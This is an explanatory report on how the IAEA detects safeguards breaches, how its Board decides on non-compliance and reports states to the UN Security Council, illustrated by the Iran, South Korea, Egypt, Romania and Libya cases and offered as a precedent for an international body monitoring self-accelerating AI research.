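# IAEA reports of safeguards non-compliance to the UN Security Council as a precedent for warnings about self-accelerating AI research

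## Who inspects, who decides and who can enforce

On 9 September 2026 the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) voted to report Iran to the United Nations Security Council for failing to cooperate with nuclear inspectors. It was the first such report on Iran in 20 years, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, and a report to the Security Council is the most serious warning its Board can give. Suppose an international body found, in confidential data, that a company's artificial intelligence (AI) research had begun to accelerate itself rapidly. Could it warn governments in a similar way, and what would the warning achieve?

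AI research is self-accelerating when AI systems do a growing share of it, so that each advance speeds up the next. A tool that doubles researchers' speed once does not count, because the pace then settles at its new level. Suppose a developer (a company or laboratory that trains the most capable AI models) needs twelve months to build a model, and each model cuts the time needed for its successor by a third. The next models would take eight months, then a little over five, then less than four. Outsiders could easily miss this change, since the best evidence of it would be in the developer's own records. An international monitoring body would hold such records in confidence and answer to several states, but no such body exists as of December 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, has the task of assessing existing research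 and has no right to a developer's internal data. The IAEA, by contrast, has decades of experience monitoring nuclear programs.

### What states declare and what inspectors measure

The IAEA's work in most countries rests on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and agree to let the IAEA verify this. In return, the treaty recognises their right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. Five states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) may keep the weapons they already had, but they undertake to negotiate towards disarmament. These five are also the permanent members of the Security Council.

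Verification is done through accounting, inspections and monitoring, which are together called safeguards. Each non-nuclear-weapon state makes a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA that requires it to declare all its holdings of certain nuclear materials and the related facilities. Iran's agreement dates from 1974, according to *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a Congressional Research Service study for the US Congress.

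States must also supply design information about new facilities. An older rule let a state wait until 180 days before it brought nuclear material into a new plant. The current rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran announced in 2007 that it would return to the older rule, and later used this to defend its failure to disclose an enrichment plant at Fordow before September 2009. The Congressional Research Service points out that Iran's safeguards agreement does not allow one side to change such arrangements alone.

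Inspectors then check the declarations. Their basic method, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, is to count items such as fuel assemblies or containers of uranium powder, measure some of their properties, and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records. The US Department of Energy (2021) lists other measures, including surveillance, seals that reveal tampering, and environmental sampling, which can detect traces of nuclear material. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the IAEA conducted nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, and acquired over 2,800 commercial satellite images.

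Stocktaking works best for material that a state has declared and is a poor way to find a plant that the state has kept secret. Comprehensive agreements give the IAEA authority to look for undeclared material, but in practice its inspections under them cover only declared facilities and activities. An additional protocol, a second agreement that a state may choose to accept, is meant to narrow this gap by requiring the state to provide more information and open every building on a nuclear site at short notice. According to the IAEA, inspectors usually give at least 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours when they are already inspecting the site. They may examine records, take environmental samples and use radiation detectors.

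According to the IAEA, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force at the end of June 2025, and 144 of them also had additional protocols. Iran is not among the 144. It signed a protocol in 2003 without ratifying it, stopped applying it in 2006, resumed under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped again in 2021.

Even with full access, the IAEA needs time to reach certainty. When a state has both agreements, the agency can eventually draw the "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The European Union's diplomatic service, the EEAS, reported in June 2026 that the IAEA had drawn this conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others. According to *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, by the former Australian diplomat Trevor Findlay (2016), Australia and Canada waited many years for the conclusion despite cooperating fully.

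The IAEA's inspection powers are also limited because safeguards are tied to nuclear material. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's Director General, said in 2005 that the agency had no "all-encompassing mandate to look for every computer study on weaponization". Inspectors may ask to visit a place where no nuclear material is present, but member states disagree about how far that right extends. AI research consists largely of computer work, so a monitoring body with a similar mandate would miss most of what it was set up to find.

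### The Secretariat and the Board

The IAEA separates establishing the facts from judging them. The Secretariat establishes the facts. Its staff are inspectors, analysts and other experts who work under the Director General, currently Rafael Grossi. The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, forbids them to take instructions from any government or to disclose industrial secrets they learn through their work. Member states promise not to try to influence them. Their independence is limited, however, because the Board appoints the Director General, with the approval of the IAEA's full membership, and he works under the Board's authority.

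The second task belongs to the Board, which consists of 35 states. The outgoing Board designates the ten states most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the leading state of any region those ten leave out. The General Conference, the annual meeting of all IAEA members, elects the other 22 by region. Board members are governments with allies and rivals, and a state under suspicion may itself have a seat, as Iraq did in 1991.

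The Secretariat reports the facts, but only the Board can make a finding of non-compliance, which is a formal decision that a state has breached its safeguards agreement. *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* (Findlay, 2015) counted eight states that the Secretariat had reported to the Board for violations. The Board found six of them in non-compliance but made no such finding against the other two, Egypt and South Korea.

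Under this arrangement, inspectors supply evidence and analysis, and governments take responsibility for the accusation. Findlay defends it because it protects the Secretariat's reputation as a neutral technical body. The drawback is that political controversy has surrounded every case. Board members vote only when they cannot reach consensus, and support for findings fell steadily across the four votes Findlay compared, from Iraq in 1991 to Syria in 2011. He takes this as a sign that the Board has become more politicised, but he acknowledges that the cases had also become more technical and the evidence more ambiguous.

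When the Board does vote, each state has one vote and a simple majority of those voting is enough. No state has a veto, so China and Russia, both permanent members of the Security Council, could not prevent the report on Iran. On 9 September 2026, they and Niger voted against the resolution, while 23 states voted for it and eight abstained. The remaining member could not vote because it had fallen behind with its payments.

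The Board itself has modest means of pressure. It can call on a state to correct the breach, and it can demand a particular step without delay if it considers this essential and urgent for verification. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut or suspend the state's assistance from the IAEA or its members and ask for the return of materials and equipment. It can also recommend that the state lose the rights and privileges of membership, but the General Conference must approve this by a two-thirds majority.

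These measures are unlikely to stop a determined government, especially one that can run its nuclear programme without outside help. They can also backfire, because a state that loses assistance or membership rights may leave the IAEA, and perhaps the NPT as well, and the inspectors then lose their access. Findlay gives this as the reason the Board has tended not to use these measures and to report the state to the Security Council instead.

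### The Security Council and the veto

The fifteen-member Security Council gets its power to compel states from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39 it determines whether a threat to international peace exists. It can then call for provisional measures under Article 40, or impose measures short of force under Article 41, including a complete or partial break in economic relations. Article 42 allows it to take military action. UN members must carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 their duties under the Charter override those under any other treaty.

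The Security Council can make the Board's requests legally binding, as it did with Iran in 2006. The Board had urged Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable as reactor fuel or, at higher concentrations, in weapons. Iran had no legal duty to agree until the Council made the suspension mandatory in Resolution 1696. The Council did this although the NPT recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy.

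A report from the Board does not oblige the Council to use these powers or take any other action. Findlay describes the Council as a cautious body with a heavy workload. It may ignore the report, issue a non-binding presidential statement, or go further and adopt a resolution to tell the state to cooperate with inspectors. Sanctions usually come later, if at all, and often build up over several resolutions. The UN General Assembly also receives the Board's report, but the Assembly's resolutions are not binding.

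A Security Council resolution on a matter of substance needs nine votes in favour, and any permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States) can veto it by voting against it. An abstention by a permanent member does not block it. Kelsey Davenport and Shaghayegh Chris Rostampour wrote in the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) that Council action on the September report was unlikely because China and Russia had both condemned it. A veto blocks only the Council's own action, so it cannot cancel the Board's finding or keep the report from reaching the Council.

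### Why a report is not a referral

Under the IAEA's Statute, the Board "reports" non-compliance to the Security Council. Journalists often write that the IAEA "referred" a country to the Council, and even Directors General have used the word, to the annoyance of the IAEA's lawyers. The distinction affects who is responsible afterwards. A referral suggests that the Board hands the case over and, in Findlay's phrase, "washes its hands of it". When the Board reports a case, it informs the Council and goes on dealing with the case itself.

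In practice, inspections continue wherever the state permits them, and the Director General keeps reporting to the Board, in difficult cases at each of its regular meetings in March, June, September and December. If the Security Council places new demands on the state, the Secretariat normally has to verify those too, so a report to the Council tends to increase the IAEA's work. In its resolution of 9 September, the Board asked Grossi to report Iran's non-compliance to the Council, but it also repeated its own call on Iran to remedy the breach.

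The Board can report a case to the Council without asking for punishment. Findlay recounts that it reported Romania and Libya "for information purposes only", and the Council took no action. The Council has considered taking a case away from the IAEA only once, in 1991, when it thought of giving the Iraqi nuclear file to the UN Special Commission, a separate inspection body. It left the file with the IAEA.

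## What counts as non-compliance, and whether the Board must report it

There is no agreed definition of when a breach of a safeguards agreement becomes non-compliance. A clerical error in a reactor's records, a laboratory that a government forgot to declare, and a hidden enrichment plant all breach the state's agreement in some way, but few governments would want the Board to report a clerical error to the Security Council. The Board works from the IAEA's 1956 Statute and the model that the IAEA has used since 1972 to draft comprehensive safeguards agreements. The two documents describe the Board's duties in different words, and lawyers still disagree about how they fit together.

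### What the texts require

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors "shall report any non-compliance" to the Director General, who passes their report to the Board. The Board "shall call upon" the state to remedy at once any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred", and "shall report the non-compliance" to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. "Shall" normally creates a binding duty, so in theory, as Findlay notes, the procedure is clear and automatic. But the article does not define non-compliance or set a deadline for the report.

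The IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), does not contain the word "non-compliance". Paragraph 18 lets the Board demand an urgent step from a state, but only after a report from the Director General. The Board does not have to find a breach, and it can act even while the state is contesting the matter through a dispute procedure.

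Paragraph 19 covers more serious doubts. If the Board examines the Director General's information and finds that the IAEA is "not able to verify" that the state has diverted none of its nuclear material to weapons, it "may" make the reports that Article XII.C provides for. Before it acts, it must consider how much assurance the safeguards measures have given and allow the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. The state cannot take the finding to arbitration, because paragraph 22 sends most disputes about the agreement to an arbitral tribunal but excludes findings under paragraph 19.

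The IAEA may also have to notify the Council when a state has broken no rule. Under Article III.B.4 of the Statute, the agency "shall notify" the Council if its work raises questions "within the competence of the Security Council", which has the main responsibility for international peace and security. So far the Board has used the article to reinforce a finding of non-compliance, as in its resolutions on Iran of 2005 and June 2025. In the 2025 resolution, according to the UK government (2025), the Board cited the Director General's inability to give assurance that Iran's nuclear programme was exclusively peaceful. A body that monitored AI research might need such a provision more than the IAEA does, because a developer whose research was accelerating itself would not necessarily be violating any agreement.

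### Diversion, refusal and inability to verify

In *IAEA safeguards* (2022), John Carlson, a fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, defines non-compliance as a material breach, the violation of a provision essential to the agreement's purpose. He reasons that only a breach this serious deserves the Security Council's attention. He says the Board can find non-compliance if a state has diverted nuclear material or refuses to cooperate, or if the IAEA cannot verify that no diversion has taken place.

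Diversion means using nuclear material for a forbidden purpose, above all to make a weapon. A finding of diversion does not require catching the state removing the material from a peaceful plant. Since inspectors are unlikely to find a finished bomb, the model agreement covers diversion to weapons "or for purposes unknown". According to Findlay, the Secretariat takes this to mean that it must establish only that the material is unaccounted for, not what the state wanted it for.

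A state's refusal to cooperate is enough for a finding of non-compliance because it stops the safeguards agreement from working. If a state blocks a special inspection, which the IAEA can request when routine inspections leave its questions unanswered, or ignores an urgent demand under paragraph 18, the Board does not need to decide whether the state has diverted nuclear material. Carlson makes an exception for temporary obstacles, such as a serious safety problem at a site, as long as the state tries in good faith to find another way to satisfy the inspectors.

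Minor obstruction is harder to judge. Findlay retells a story from Hans Blix, who led UN weapons inspectors in Iraq before the 2003 war. A television interviewer asked Blix how much obstruction would justify a report to the Council. Blix answered that a flat tyre on an Iraqi escort's car was an accident, but that two or three on the same trip might be serious. When pressed on where he drew the line, he said, "Somewhere between one and two." He later called the answer flippant, but he had not wanted to tell Iraq how much obstruction he would tolerate.

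The third possibility, inability to verify, applies when the evidence remains inconclusive after the IAEA has done what it can. The cause may be a state's refusal to give access, lost records, a dismantled laboratory or samples that contradict a declaration. An AI monitoring body with a similar rule could warn governments that a developer's records were too incomplete to rule out self-accelerating research, without first having to prove the acceleration.

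Many irregularities never lead to a finding of non-compliance. Carlson notes that the Secretariat has settled some cases of undeclared nuclear material without involving the Board. The Secretariat calls a mismatch in the records a "discrepancy" and uses "anomaly" for more worrying signs, such as tampering with a seal or turning away an inspector. An anomaly may go to the Board, and it can lead to a finding if the state leaves it unresolved.

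### How strong the evidence must be

Carlson uses the usual standard of proof in international fact-finding, the balance of probabilities. The Board can conclude that a state has diverted material if the evidence makes diversion more likely than not, but not merely because nobody knows what happened to the material. When a state has failed to declare something, however, Carlson presumes that the failure may be part of a plan to divert and expects the state to show otherwise. Bad training or a weak regulator might explain a few undeclared experiments, but an undeclared enrichment plant would be much harder to explain.

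This test is hard to reconcile with the phrase "not able to verify". If the evidence suggested a 30 per cent chance of diversion, diversion would be less likely than not, but the IAEA still could not verify that none had occurred. Carlson's presumption reduces the problem, because a state's failure to give a good explanation makes diversion more probable. The Board must still decide how much doubt it can accept, and paragraph 19 sets no threshold.

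In practice the Board's standard for finding non-compliance has not been very high. In the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*, Peter Jenkins, a former British governor on the Board, reviewed the five cases of non-compliance it had reported by then. Its members had not insisted on proof in any of them, and sometimes grounds for suspicion had been enough. They also had not required evidence that a state intended to build a weapon, as opposed to gaining the capacity to produce one. The later case of Syria was similar. In 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance after the Director General concluded that a building destroyed by an Israeli air attack was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared.

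### Material that a state never declared

Some legal critics argue that the IAEA has no authority over undeclared activity. In their view, the inspectors' job is to check what the state has declared, and a state diverts material only if it removes some of that declared stock. The IAEA's 2001 glossary gives this view some support, since it describes diversion, under comprehensive agreements, as the "undeclared removal of declared nuclear material from a safeguarded facility".

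Carlson replies that the glossary entry was an example, not a definition. States promise to accept safeguards on *all* nuclear material in their peaceful activities, and paragraph 19 refers to material "required to be safeguarded", which includes material that a state should have declared but did not. The model agreement also allows inspections beyond declared facilities, and the IAEA took the broader view when it acted on Iraq in 1991 and North Korea in 1993. If the critics were right, a state could avoid the ban on diversion by not declaring its material.

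Carlson's argument is stronger. Even the glossary lists failure to declare nuclear material as an example of non-compliance, alongside diversion. But his answer does not cover weapons research that uses no nuclear material.

Iran has made the narrower objection that the Board had no legal basis for reporting it in 2006 because the inspectors had never concluded that there was "non-compliance". In *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, Pierre Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, answers with the example of Libya. He points out that the Director General's report on Libya also avoided the word, as the Secretariat's reports have done since 2003. The report described a "breach" of Libya's "obligation to comply", which means the same thing. The Board itself found non-compliance and reported Libya to the Council.

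### South Korea, step by step

In August 2004, while preparing its first declaration under its additional protocol, South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000 without declaring the work. The Director General gave the details that November in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). The scientists had made only 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. It averaged 10.2 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, but some of it reached 77 per cent. Fuel for a common type of power reactor needs about 3 per cent.

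Inspectors also learned of older work. In the 1980s South Korea produced about 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal and later used a little of it in the laser experiments. In 1982 scientists in Seoul dissolved a small fuel assembly from a research reactor to study how to separate plutonium from uranium. The assembly contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, far less than a bomb requires.

South Korea had not been open about any of this. In 1983 it had reported the dissolved assembly to the IAEA as discarded and never used in a reactor. Inspectors' samples showed traces of plutonium in 1997, but South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment when the agency raised the matter two years later. It refused visits to its laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. In March 2004 it let inspectors in but did not allow them to take environmental samples.

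Applied to these facts, paragraph 19 works as follows:

1. The Board needs relevant information from the Director General. It had this in his report of 11 November 2004.
2. The information must concern material that South Korea had to place under safeguards. The Director General confirmed that South Korea should have reported the uranium in the laser experiments and the solution containing plutonium.
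3. The Board asks whether the IAEA can verify that no diversion has occurred. In November 2004 it could not yet do so fully. South Korea had dismantled the laboratories that made the uranium metal, so inspectors could not confirm how much they had produced. Officials said that no operating records of the plutonium experiment remained. The report, which Reuters had obtained, stated that the agency was still checking whether South Korea's declarations were correct and complete, according to China Daily (2004).
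4. The Board considers how much assurance the safeguards measures have provided. Here South Korea's position was stronger. Its additional protocol had been in force since February. Inspectors had interviewed scientists and sealed the main parts of the equipment, and the agency's calculations agreed with the enrichment levels that South Korea had declared.
5. The state has an opportunity to reassure the Board. South Korea filed the missing accounting reports, gave access to people and places, and said that the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge.
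6. The Board "may" then report the state to the Council. It chose not to.

The Board agreed instead on a conclusion, issued by its chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, on 26 November. The published text (IAEA, 2004) described South Korea's failure to report its activities as of "serious concern", but noted that the quantities had "not been significant", that nothing indicated the experiments had continued, and that South Korea was cooperating. The Board passed no resolution and made no finding.

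The open questions at the third step would have allowed a finding of non-compliance that November, so the decision depended on the assurances South Korea gave afterwards. Refusal to cooperate would have been a weaker basis for a finding, because the IAEA had requested the two visits to the laser centre "as a transparency measure", before the additional protocol took effect, and South Korea probably had no duty to accept them.

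Politics also influenced the outcome. Findlay reports that South Korea lobbied hard in Washington against a report to the Council because it did not want to be equated with North Korea and Iran. The US ambassador then told the Board that the violation was not worth reporting. South Korea was also taking part in the six-nation talks on North Korea's weapons, and the Board had not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were much more severe. Later evidence, unavailable to the Board in 2004, supported its lenient judgment. In its safeguards report for 2007, the Secretariat concluded that all nuclear material in South Korea remained in peaceful use.

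### Egypt, Romania and Libya

If the Board had gone by the amount of undeclared material, its decisions in four cases would look very different:

| Case | What the state had not declared | How it came to light | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1992 | Processing of 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985 | A new government disclosed it | Reported it to the Council for information |
| Libya, 2004 | A nuclear weapons programme, including enrichment equipment | Libya disclosed it when it gave the programme up | Made a finding and reported it for information |
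| South Korea, 2004 | 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, 154 kilograms of uranium metal and the plutonium experiment | South Korea disclosed the laser work, and inspectors uncovered more | Made no finding and no report |
| Egypt, 2005 | 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride, 3 kilograms of uranium metal, 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds and some enriched fuel rods | IAEA staff noticed signs of it in scientific publications | Made no finding and no report |

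Egypt had also irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories. Egypt said it had been unsure of its obligations, especially for small quantities used in research. In February 2005 the Director General described Egypt's repeated failures to report as "a matter of concern", and the Board again only endorsed its chair's summary.

Goldschmidt lists and rejects the reasons that probably persuaded the Board. Egyptian scientists had published some of the work, but if publication were an excuse, any state could protect a secret programme by publishing something about it. Some of the activities were 15 to 40 years old, but the irradiation experiments had run from 1990 to 2003. The quantities were small, but Iran had tested its centrifuges with only 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, and the Board had not considered that trivial. He concedes that neither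 Egypt nor South Korea showed signs of military involvement or of a systematic effort to evade safeguards. This seems the most convincing reason for treating them differently from Iran.

Egypt's case was a little more complicated than the Board's response suggested. Inspectors later found particles of highly enriched uranium at the same research centre. The IAEA stated in its public safeguards summary for 2008 that the issues raised in 2005 were "no longer outstanding", although it had still not identified the source of the particles. Egypt believed they had arrived on contaminated transport containers.

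The Romanian case involved less material than either of these. South Korea's fuel assembly had held about seven times as much plutonium, although its scientists had processed only part of it. In 1992 Romania's new government found that the regime of Nicolae Ceaușescu had secretly processed plutonium, and it asked the IAEA to carry out a special inspection. Blix, then Director General, told the Board that the small quantity did not free Romania from "scrupulously observing" its agreement. The Board accepted that Romania had corrected the breach and asked Blix to report it to the Council "for information purposes". The report did Romania's new leaders no harm, and ElBaradei, then Blix's adviser, wrote that they wanted to discredit Ceaușescu further.

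Libya's breach was by far the most serious of the four. It had bought enrichment equipment through the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, and it had documents related to weapon design. In December 2003 it renounced the programme and let inspectors in. The following March the Board found Libya non-compliant but asked the Director General to report this to the Security Council "for information purposes only", and it praised Libya for correcting the breach. Findlay explains that Libya wanted to be sure no Council member would use the report to justify an attack. Other governments hoped that mild treatment would encourage Iran to cooperate. The phrase could not legally bind the Council, but the Council's five permanent members also sat on the Board and had at least not objected to it. The Council's president responded with a statement welcoming Libya's decision to give up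 the programme.

In both cases that went to the Council, the government had disclosed the breach and had little to fear from a report. South Korea did fear one, because by 2004 the dispute over Iran had made non-compliance a much more damaging label. An AI monitoring body could face the same pressure. If governments came to associate its reports with punishment, they would probably resist them most in mild or uncertain cases, where an early warning might be most useful.

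### Must the Board report what it finds?

In November 2003 the IAEA's legal counsel advised that reporting a finding to the Council "is discretionary, and that discretion lies with the Board". Findlay quotes the opinion, which the Secretariat did not share with the Board. The opinion relies on the word "may" in paragraph 19. The Secretariat also cites the records of the committee that negotiated the model agreement, which it says show an intention to preserve the agency's rights under Article XII.C while giving it more flexibility in its conclusions and their consequences.

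Laura Rockwood, a former legal adviser to the IAEA, argues that a state's safeguards agreement should govern how the Board responds to a breach, because the Statute's safeguards provisions take effect only through such an agreement. She points out that some states with safeguards agreements are not members of the IAEA, so a duty to report them would be hard to base on a Statute they never joined.

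Carlson reads "may" as confirming that the Board can make a finding and report it even when the proof is incomplete, not as allowing the Board to keep a finding from the Council. The negotiators expected that the IAEA would rarely be able to prove diversion, and they wanted the Board to be able to act on a well-founded suspicion. Carlson accepts that the inspection powers in Article XII.A depend on agreements with states, but he argues that Article XII.C sets out rights and responsibilities of the IAEA that those agreements do not change.

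Carlson's evidence comes from the same negotiations that the Secretariat cites. He relies on a 1984 review that American participants wrote for the US government and participants from other countries checked. The IAEA's official records of the talks are not public, so outsiders cannot easily compare the two accounts.

His reading is still more persuasive, because it gives both words a purpose. If the Board could withhold any finding it made under a comprehensive agreement, the "shall" in Article XII.C would mean very little in the many states that have such an agreement. Paragraph 19 of the non-members' agreements also weakens Rockwood's point about them, because it refers to Article XII.C.

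The dispute has limited practical importance. In the cases described here, the Board avoided a report by making no finding, and even Goldschmidt, who insists on the duty to report, accepts that the Board may decline to make a finding if the circumstances do not warrant it. The Board can also delay a report after making a finding, as it did with Iran in 2005 and again in 2025. In its June 2025 statement, Britain acknowledged that the Board "is required" to make the report but did not specify a date. The resolution of September 2026, as quoted by Al-Monitor (2026), requests a report "in accordance with the relevant provisions of the IAEA Statute", which leaves open whether the Board had any choice.

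### Clear rules or room for judgment

Goldschmidt wants to give the Board less discretion. He calls the decisions on South Korea and Egypt "unfortunate precedents" that Iran has exploited. He proposes that whenever the Director General sends the Board a special report on one state's safeguards, the Board should treat it as a report of non-compliance unless it explicitly states otherwise. He also wants the Board to revisit the South Korean and Egyptian cases, find both states non-compliant, and report them to the Council for information.

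He combines this with two standing resolutions that would not name any country. The Security Council would adopt them in advance, so that it agreed on the consequences before it knew whose ally they would affect. Under one, a state that announced its withdrawal from the NPT after being found in non-compliance would automatically count as a threat to international peace, and would have to surrender the nuclear materials and equipment it had received under safeguards. Under the other, a state in non-compliance that did not cooperate fully would have to temporarily stop enriching uranium and separating plutonium from spent fuel.

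If every special report amounted to an accusation, the Secretariat might avoid them and mention problems in its less detailed annual report instead. Goldschmidt thinks this unlikely, because the Secretariat would lose credibility if it played down a breach that later turned out to be part of a secret programme. He says less about the Board. Some of its members might become more reluctant to vote for a finding of non-compliance if it could trigger a compulsory halt to enrichment.

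Findlay objects that the process has benefited from flexibility and that the proposal would make it automatic. The Director General could also get around the proposal by stating that a report did not concern non-compliance. Nobody involved would want to reopen the South Korean and Egyptian cases.

In 2009, by contrast, the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, chaired by Gareth Evans of Australia and Yoriko Kawaguchi of Japan, recommended that the IAEA keep essentially to technical criteria and leave the political consequences to the Security Council. It blamed political worries for the long delay before the IAEA found Iran non-compliant. It also complained that the agency had applied a stricter standard than its own agreements require, because an inability to rule out diversion can be enough under those agreements.

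Findlay considers the recommendation ill-judged, because the governments' representatives on the Board know more about safeguards than their colleagues in New York. Jenkins, in his Arms Control Association article, adds that the Board cannot avoid political judgment, because it is expected under Article III.B.4 to recognise questions that concern international peace and security. Giving the decision to the supposedly neutral Director General might not help. ElBaradei, then Director General, openly opposed a non-compliance finding on Iran in September 2005, and Jenkins thinks it very unlikely that he would have made one.

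Jenkins also opposes a precise definition of non-compliance, because a dangerous breach might fall outside it and a majority of the Board could then use the wording as a reason not to report the breach. He thinks the Board should treat its past decisions somewhat as a court treats case law. In each of the five cases reported by the time he wrote, the undeclared activities related to producing material usable in weapons, and the state had diverted material or kept it out of safeguards. Inspectors had also reported evidence of concealment, evidence that the breach was deliberate, and at least grounds to suspect that the state wanted to be able to produce weapons.

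South Korea met part of this description, since its scientists had made small amounts of such material and some of its officials' actions looked like concealment. But the Board did not see a government seeking the capacity to make weapons. Unlike courts, however, the Board does not explain its judgments. Jenkins admits that governments could therefore disagree about what a past case established. Findlay sees a similar problem with written guidelines, because a state under suspicion would dispute words such as "significant", "deliberate" and "concealment".

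The two camps are closer on mild cases than their general positions suggest. Jenkins defends the outcome for South Korea, but concedes that a finding of non-compliance and a report to the Council would have helped the system by setting a lower threshold for doubtful cases. Findlay also thinks the Board should report such cases, at least for information, even when the state has already corrected the breach. Both would let governments decide how serious a case is, but have them tell the Council sooner.

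## Who learns of a suspected breach before the Board acts

Governments can warn the Security Council only about what they know, and the Board is often among the last to hear of a suspected breach. In practice, a suspicion passes up through several levels of the Secretariat, and staff at each level may resolve it, usually after talking to the state concerned. Findlay calls it naive to picture the process as it looks on paper, with inspectors telling the Director General, who tells the Board.

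### From the plant to Vienna

Many suspicions begin when an inspector at a nuclear plant finds that two sets of records disagree, or when the operator refuses to let the inspector into a room. The inspector can ask the operator or a government official to explain. Since the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA has encouraged inspectors to ask on the spot, without first consulting headquarters in Vienna.

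Other suspicions begin at headquarters, where a team for each country compares that country's declarations with satellite images, published material and intelligence from other governments. In these cases, a few governments may know of the problem before the IAEA does. Several governments began briefing the agency about possible secret nuclear work in Iran in the early 1990s, about ten years before an Iranian opposition group publicly made specific allegations.

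An inspector who cannot resolve a problem at the site briefs a section head on returning to Vienna. The section head reports it to the director of one of three regional divisions and to the Deputy Director General for Safeguards. The division can then ask the state for an explanation, more documents or further access. Sometimes it requests a "visit" instead of an inspection, hoping the state will treat the matter as technical. In December 1992, Blix, then Director General, requested a "visit" by inspectors to two suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea.

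The state hears of problems early because the IAEA routinely writes to it. The agency usually sends a letter after each inspection, listing what the inspectors did, any discrepancies they found, and whether these have been resolved. A second kind of letter gives the agency's conclusions for each facility over the period between two full stocktakings. The state decides who receives these letters and does not have to reply. Australia has chosen its nuclear regulator, while states with little or no nuclear material often choose the foreign ministry. The state's ambassador in Vienna, if it has one, also gets a copy.

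Every month the Deputy Director General signs a list of current discrepancies and anomalies for the Director General. Most entries are minor and have technical causes, such as broken equipment. The Deputy Director General also has to judge which suspicions are credible enough to need the Director General's attention. The Statute does not mention this post, which for many years did not exist.

### Sixty grams in North Korea

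Early in the North Korean case, the nuclear material inspectors found differed by 60 grams from what the country had reported. The IAEA's safeguards department usually counted a gap as a discrepancy only if it exceeded 100 grams. The dispute later centred on plutonium, for which the IAEA's "significant quantity", roughly the amount that could be enough for one bomb, is eight kilograms. Sixty grams is less than one per cent of that. According to the agency's glossary, a discrepancy must reach a full significant quantity before its size alone makes it an anomaly.

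Olli Heinonen, an inspector who later headed the safeguards department, thought the Director General should be told anyway. He strongly suspected that North Korea had more material than it had declared, and the country had been evasive even before it concluded its safeguards agreement. After considerable debate, the staff informed the Director General. Findlay relies here on an interview Heinonen gave more than 20 years later, so the opposing arguments are missing.

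Even so, Heinonen's reasoning was sound. A threshold in grams keeps small measurement errors from reaching the Director General, but the size of a discrepancy does not reveal its cause. A gap of 60 grams may be a weighing error or the only visible trace of a much larger stock. An AI monitoring body would have the same difficulty if a developer's records left a small amount of computing power unexplained, because the cause might be poor bookkeeping or a research project that the developer had kept out of the records.

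Staff can also disagree because they think the department has gone too far. Yousry Abushady, an Egyptian section head, rejected its conclusion that the building Israel had bombed in Syria was a nuclear reactor. He was not responsible for Syria, but he had experience designing reactors and thought the claim was impossible. Agency sources told Findlay that the department gave him a full hearing before overruling him. Abushady says he resigned in protest.

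### What the Director General can settle

A Director General who learns of a suspicion can still keep it from the Board and raise it with the state directly, by calling in its ambassador, writing to a minister or head of government, or visiting the country himself. ElBaradei asked the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation about the public allegations in September 2002, during the IAEA's General Conference, but his first written report on Iran did not reach the Board until June 2003. A Director General may also consult other member states while he looks for a solution, so some governments can learn of a case before others.

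When the Director General does go to the Board, he often begins with an oral report, which alerts the members without committing him in writing. In Romania's case, it was the only report he made. Safeguards staff then hold technical briefings, where they can share assessments they would not want to put on paper and find out how the Board would receive a more formal conclusion. The suspected state may attend. In February 2010, according to a leaked US cable that Findlay cites, Syria's ambassador and the head of its atomic energy commission sat silently at the back of a briefing on Syria.

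Directors General have differed in how much they shape the written report. By one account, Blix consulted so widely beforehand that he did not need to change the department's draft. ElBaradei asked for early drafts, questioned the findings and sometimes suggested waiting until the situation was clearer. Heinonen complains that this gave guilty states time to fix the problem before inspectors returned. Tariq Rauf, who was a senior official under ElBaradei, replies that ElBaradei never substantially altered a report and was right to make the department justify its recommendations. Both may be correct, since a Director General can decide when the Board will read a report without changing any of the facts in it.

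### What the confidentiality rules protect

Under Article VII.F of the IAEA Statute, staff must not disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their official duties. The ban is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", so an inspector may report a suspicion to a superior but not to a journalist or the inspector's own government. Under the staff regulations, the duty of secrecy continues after employment ends.

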